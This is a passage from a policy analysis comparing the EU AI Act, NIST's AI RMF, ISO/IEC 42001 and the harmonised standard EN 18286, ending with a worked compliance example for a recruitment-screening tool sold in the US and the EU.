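A more ambitious comparison came out in August 2026. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, argues that the usual control-by-control crosswalks are incomplete and sometimes misleading, and tries to build something sturdier from the AI Act, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. Dhiman, a technical programme manager in Virginia, worked from documents alone. The method was to extract each text's principles, roles, life-cycle stages, risk concepts, controls and types of evidence, map them across the three, and group the results into eight domains:

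- accountability and organisational governance;
- risk and impact assessment;
- data governance and quality;
- transparency, documentation and records;
- human oversight and autonomy;
- robustness, accuracy and security;
- life-cycle monitoring and post-market surveillance;
- governance of the value chain, third parties and general-purpose AI.

A company would keep one library of controls and one set of evidence, both arranged by domain, and link each item to every framework it applies to. If the EU moved a deadline, as it did in 2026, the company would update the links without changing the domains.

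Dhiman also argues that no mapping can remove the differences in the documents' legal status, what they govern and their concept of risk. The Act classifies systems by risk in advance, according to their intended purpose, while an organisation using the AI RMF measures risk in context.

A credit-scoring system can therefore be high-risk in EU law even if a careful measurement finds only a modest residual risk. Dhiman sensibly wants companies to record both the legal classification and the measured risk, so that nobody uses a favourable internal measurement to justify ignoring a legal duty. The contrast between classification and measurement is less sharp in the European standards, which Dhiman does not compare. Once a system is classified as high-risk, a provider following the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, also has to estimate the probability and severity of harm.

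The table of domains is less convincing than the list of differences. For human oversight, Dhiman pairs Article 14 with the Govern function and "Annex A oversight controls" but gives no control numbers, so readers can't check the match. In a worked example about software that prioritizes medical scans for a radiologist, Dhiman treats Article 14 as satisfied because the radiologist remains the decision-maker. But the radiologist could still reach an urgent scan too late if the software had put it at the bottom of the queue. Someone would have to notice the bad ordering and be able to change it.

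Dhiman acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the taxonomy in long-term field studies or controlled experiments. The claim that one control library saves work is therefore plausible but unproven. As a next step, Dhiman proposes applying the taxonomy to a portfolio of real systems, then comparing the number of duplicated controls and the rate of detected gaps with those of separate compliance programmes.

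### Paid texts and closed drafts

A crosswalk to the European drafts would need the wording of their requirements, which outsiders have trouble getting. In its December 2025 newsletter, ETUC warns that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality and refers readers to their national standards bodies for details. CEN and CENELEC's policy is to share working documents only with the bodies that take part in the work.

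JTC 21's minutes and membership list are on an internal platform. The European Commission (2025), replying to Corporate Europe Observatory, gave data protection and copyright as reasons for not sharing them widely, and pointed out that anyone can ask to take part through a national body. A researcher who joins this way to read the drafts may not be free to publish a clause-by-clause comparison of them.

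The enquiry would be the best time for outsiders to make a crosswalk, but it is short-lived and the text may change afterwards. The Commission has much better access to the drafts. In February 2025, about a dozen of its officials reviewed all the draft harmonised standards and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Outsiders would need both the old and new drafts to check whether JTC 21 had fixed those problems.

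Access should improve once the Commission cites a standard. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Public.Resource.Org* case that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling as applying only after citation, when a standard begins to have legal effect. On that reading, EN 18286 was the only AI Act standard the ruling covered by October 2026. The Commission maintains that it must refuse access to minutes, agendas and experts' contributions because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

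The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, was not satisfied that the ruling settled the matter. She noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process. When she closed the case in November, she encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions. If the Commission acts on them, outsiders may learn more about who writes the standards and how. That would help with the complaint about corporate influence, but a crosswalk author needs the draft requirements.

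New legislation could make a bigger difference. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an article for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, describes a Commission proposal for a new standardisation regulation that deals with transparency and the accessibility of standards. CEN and CENELEC (2025) accept the idea of letting people read harmonised standards for free but insist on keeping their copyright.

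Being able to read the standards for free would be enough for a company that wants to check its own product, but may not be for someone who wants to publish the requirements side by side or put them in an open database like the one Hernandez and colleagues built. Copyright may also be why Microsoft printed NIST's outcomes in full but only the titles of ISO's clauses, so readers can compare NIST's outcomes only with ISO's headings.

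JTC 21 is preparing its own overview. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, it will explain key terms and how the harmonised standards relate to each other and to the Act, but will contain no requirements or guidance. It should help a provider find the relevant European standard, but the provider will still have to read the requirement and check the product against it to find out whether an existing log, manual or bias test is good enough.

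## What a provider selling in several markets can reuse

A company can already check its existing work against a finished European standard for one part of the Act, the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk AI systems. The standard is EN 18286, developed by JTC 21's WG 2. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* (2026) reported that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

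### What the citation covers

A provider that follows EN 18286 gains a presumption of conformity with only a small part of the Act. Annex ZA of the enquiry draft, CEN/CLC JTC 21's *prEN 18286* (2025), links the standard's clauses to Article 17(1), the first sentence of Article 11(1) on technical documentation, and Article 72 on monitoring after sale. The risk management link applies only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9. The annex lists Article 17(2), on adapting the quality management system to the provider's size, as not covered. It gives no presumption that a hiring tool's logs, manual or override function meet Articles 12 to 14.

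The published edition has its own Annex ZA, which takes precedence over the draft's, and JTC 21 changed the text after the enquiry. In iTeh's standards catalogue, the scope is now primarily organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service. In *EN 18286*, webinar slides from the British standards body BSI, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) cite clauses 8.9 and 9.7, which the enquiry draft doesn't have. The clause numbers and requirements below come from the October 2025 draft, so a company should check each one against the published edition before relying on it.

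### Where EN 18286 departs from ISO/IEC 42001

The draft of EN 18286 defines quality as the characteristics of an object that fulfil regulatory requirements. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general quality standard, which includes customers' expectations. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own AI objectives, within a policy that commits it to meeting applicable requirements. Halving the time recruiters spend on CVs would therefore be an acceptable objective under ISO/IEC 42001, but not a quality objective under EN 18286. Keeping unequal shortlisting within a set limit could be a quality objective under EN 18286.

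Clause 4.4 of the draft then requires a written strategy for regulatory compliance, which has no equivalent in ISO/IEC 42001. For each of the Act's essential requirements, the provider chooses one or more of four routes:

- a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal;
- common specifications, which the Commission can adopt by an implementing act;
- another standard;
- another technical specification or solution, including one the provider developed itself.

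For the first two routes, the provider mainly has to record which requirements it met through them. For the other routes, it must justify its measures and supply objective evidence that they meet each requirement.

This clause allows a provider to use older work in a European compliance file. Under the fourth route, a provider could submit a bias test it designed for the AI RMF, if it can show why the test is good enough. In October 2026 every provider was in much the same position on logging, transparency, oversight and bias, because the Commission had not yet cited a standard on any of these topics.

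ISO/IEC 42001 addresses monitoring after sale through a clause on evaluating the performance of the management system and a control on operating and monitoring AI systems (A.6.2.6). The draft of EN 18286 requires more. The provider must monitor a system from when it is put on the market or into service until nobody uses it. The provider must gather information from deployers, logs, authorities and complaints, as applicable, and draw on feedback from the people affected. It must also define what counts as a breach of its quality objectives, which could be a single event, a series of events or a gradual drift in performance.

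A hiring tool often runs on the employer's own systems, where the provider can't see the results. In that case, the provider must include any monitoring requirements needed to reduce risk in the instructions for use. A US provider that has never asked its customers for shortlisting figures may have to change its contracts as well as its instructions.

Incident reporting differs most. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on communicating incidents to users (A.8.4), but it sets no deadline for reporting them to an authority. The draft of EN 18286 requires the provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to the system, or considers such a link reasonably plausible. The limit is two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

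A breach of the legal obligations that protect fundamental rights also counts as a serious incident, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could trigger the 15-day limit. The Act also applies the two-day limit to "widespread infringements", which are broadly breaches that harm people in several member states, but the draft's list omits them. A provider whose tool discriminated across Europe could therefore follow the draft's timetable and report too late.

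ISO/IEC 42001 and the draft of EN 18286 are closer on changes to systems. Both require, in nearly the same words, that an organisation control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. The draft also directs the provider to look for any "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

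A provider that retrains its tool every month can describe such changes in advance. The draft suggests documenting the expected effect on performance, the test methods, the numerical limits for accepting an update, and the cumulative effect of the planned changes. An auditor could see from an ordinary release log that the company manages its updates, but not whether the original assessment still covers this month's version.

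### How much the standards have in common

Annex D of the draft matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001. It pairs the introductory clauses, management responsibility, planning, support and performance evaluation with their ISO counterparts, and "Product realization" with ISO's clause on operation. It lists no counterpart for the compliance strategy or for any of clause 9, which covers monitoring, suppliers, changes and incidents.

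This table is a poor guide to how much work carries over. It matches only main clauses and leaves out Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, which contains the controls on data, suppliers, system monitoring and incidents. The blank beside clause 9 is also misleading. According to a note in the draft, JTC 21 adapted clause 9.6.1, on correcting failures to meet requirements, from clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, and copied clause 9.6.2, on documenting those corrections, word for word from the same clause.

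In similar notes elsewhere, CEN/CLC JTC 21 identified the general clause on management responsibility, the quality policy and the quality objectives as modified ISO text. The optional process for staff to report concerns comes from ISO's guidance in Annex B. According to the notes, the criteria for the policy and the objectives changed because of the regulatory purpose. A company can keep the procedure for approving its AI policy, for example, but it has to rewrite the policy.

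Naderi and colleagues matched the management clauses in much the same way in July 2026, after the formal vote on the final text. They rated the overlap as "high" in all six areas they compared, but this is their own assessment and they give no method for it. They say EN 18286's additions include the compliance strategy, requirements for each system, testing, data procedures, technical documentation, monitoring and incident reporting. Their slides also estimate, in percentages, how much of EN 18286 a provider of systems that are *not* high-risk could use. These percentages don't measure the overlap with ISO/IEC 42001.

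A percentage for how much a provider can reuse would be hard to interpret, even if it were calculated methodically. Counting clauses, for example, might give document control the same weight as monitoring every hiring tool on the European market.

### What a certificate is worth

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity because the Commission has not cited that standard, and the Commission's finding on Article 17 makes a citation unlikely. The certificate also covers the organisation, so the auditor may never have tested the tool that a European employer buys.

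The certificate is still evidence that an outside auditor has seen a working system of document control, staff training, internal audits and management reviews, all of which a provider needs for EN 18286. The draft does not require a separate quality management system. It recommends, for example, that makers of medical devices build the new requirements into their existing processes. A company with a certified AI management system could do the same and keep one set of procedures, with an additional file for each high-risk system.

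A provider may not need to buy another certificate. For most uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself under a procedure called internal control. BSI's slides claim that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system in the EU will have to undergo a third-party assessment, but this overstates the Act, and BSI sells such assessments. A certificate for EN 18286 might reassure customers, but the presumption of conformity comes from following the cited standard, with or without certification.

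### The dispute over separate European standards

Satisfying two similar standards is a burden, especially for a small company. JTC 21 could have reduced it, but turned down joint development with ISO and IEC on two subjects, risk management and trustworthiness, citing the European context. Bisconti and Galisai favour importing clauses from global standards wherever possible and writing European ones only where the law has no global counterpart.

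For EN 18286, JTC 21 adapted parts of ISO/IEC 42001 for the management clauses and wrote new text for duties such as reporting to authorities. Risk management is harder to adapt because ISO/IEC 42001 also counts consequences for the company itself. JTC 21 would have had to change the central concept of the ISO clauses to use them, and the shared wording would then have saved companies little work and might have misled them.

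The case for separate European standards is weaker for technical matters. A format for recording events can work the same way in Texas and in Germany, and JTC 21 accepted this when it made ISO/IEC 24970 a normative reference in its logging draft. Separate European text on a technical matter would need a specific legal reason.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed allowing wider use of specifications from outside the official European standards bodies. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree, and even then not every popular document could be used to show compliance. A detailed technical specification for logging or testing would have a better chance than the AI RMF, which would be a weak candidate because it doesn't define what a system must achieve to pass.

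### What US law gives in return

US states have offered companies a more direct legal reward for following these documents. Under Colorado's 2024 AI statute, a company that discovered and fixed its own violation could use compliance with either the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 as part of an affirmative defence, which it would have had to prove. Colorado has since replaced that statute, so a compliance plan that relies on the 2024 defence needs checking against the new law.

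The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, similarly protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework for AI. The AI RMF should qualify, and ISO/IEC 42001 arguably does too.

These defences help a company after something has gone wrong. They don't prove that a product met any particular requirement when it went on sale, and European authorities have no duty to recognise them.

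### A recruitment tool sold in the US and the EU

Suppose a US company sells a recruitment-screening system at home and wants to offer it in Europe. It follows the AI RMF and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In a test with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the system shortlists 300 of the men and 240 of the women. The women's rate of 24% is 0.8 times the men's rate of 30%.

American recruiters will recognise that number from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under those guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. The system's ratio is exactly four-fifths. If it had shortlisted one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.797.

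The ratio also doesn't reflect the size of the test. If the system treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap of at least six percentage points in only about one in 400 tests of this size. With 100 men and 100 women, the same rates would still give a ratio of 0.8, but chance would produce a gap that large in about one in three tests. The company should therefore keep the underlying counts, because the ratio alone is weak evidence under any of the documents.

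The company also tests the override by having staff act as recruiters and reverse 50 of the system's rejections. The system restores all 50 applicants to the shortlist, but in three cases it has already sent a rejection email.

| Document | Use of the 0.8 ratio | Use of the override test | What remains to be decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Result for Measure 2.11 | Evidence for Manage 2.4 | Whether the results fit the company's own risk tolerance |
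| ISO/IEC 42001 | Input to the impact assessment (A.5.4) and testing records (A.6.2.4) | Testing records (A.6.2.4) | Whether the company followed its process and acted on the results |
| EN 18286, October 2025 draft | Test result to compare with a limit in the test plan (8.4) | Test result to compare with a limit in the test plan (8.4) | Whether this version passed |
| Drafts on risk, bias and oversight | Evidence of possible interference with the right to non-discrimination | Evidence on the override and reversal functions | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

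Under the AI RMF, the company could document both results, decide that they fall within its risk tolerance and plan improvements for later. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would mainly check whether the company had a testing process, followed it and dealt with what it found.

The draft of EN 18286, by contrast, requires test plans with numerical limits, ranges or other verifiable measures for accepting the results. The company must set its limit before testing and justify it in terms of the harm to applicants, so it can't get a result of 0.8 and then declare 0.8 acceptable. Citing the US four-fifths guideline would not be enough, since it is not a measure of acceptable risk under European law.

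The three emails also matter more in Europe. The override worked in the database, but the system had already emailed rejections to three people, who may have stopped pursuing the job. A short delay before the system sends rejections would probably fix this, and the company would then have to repeat the test on the corrected version.

Most of the test design, the software and the records can be used again. For the EU, the company would have to add:

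- a compliance strategy that names the chosen route for each essential requirement;
- acceptance criteria based on harm to applicants;
- tests with data suited to European applicants, whose qualifications and CVs may differ from those in the US data;
- logs that meet Article 12, and a retention period that takes account of irreversible harm;
- instructions that tell employers how to interpret rankings, override them and report problems;
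- a monitoring system that collects results from those employers, and a procedure for reporting serious incidents on time;
- technical documentation tied to the version on sale, an EU declaration of conformity, CE marking and registration in the EU database;
- an authorised representative in the EU, because the company has no establishment there.

The company should also talk to workers before it finalizes the tests. The draft of EN 18286 only recommends that providers consider consulting the people affected, but its recruitment example calls consultation with workers and their representatives "essential" for knowing which impacts to investigate. For instance, a test that compares men and women won't reveal that the system marks down people who took time off to care for a relative.

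Recruitment falls under the December 2027 deadline. The company can start on the strategy, the monitoring system and the incident procedure now, because EN 18286 is final. It would be sensible to build the override and logging functions early but keep their settings easy to change, since the standards that will specify them are still drafts.
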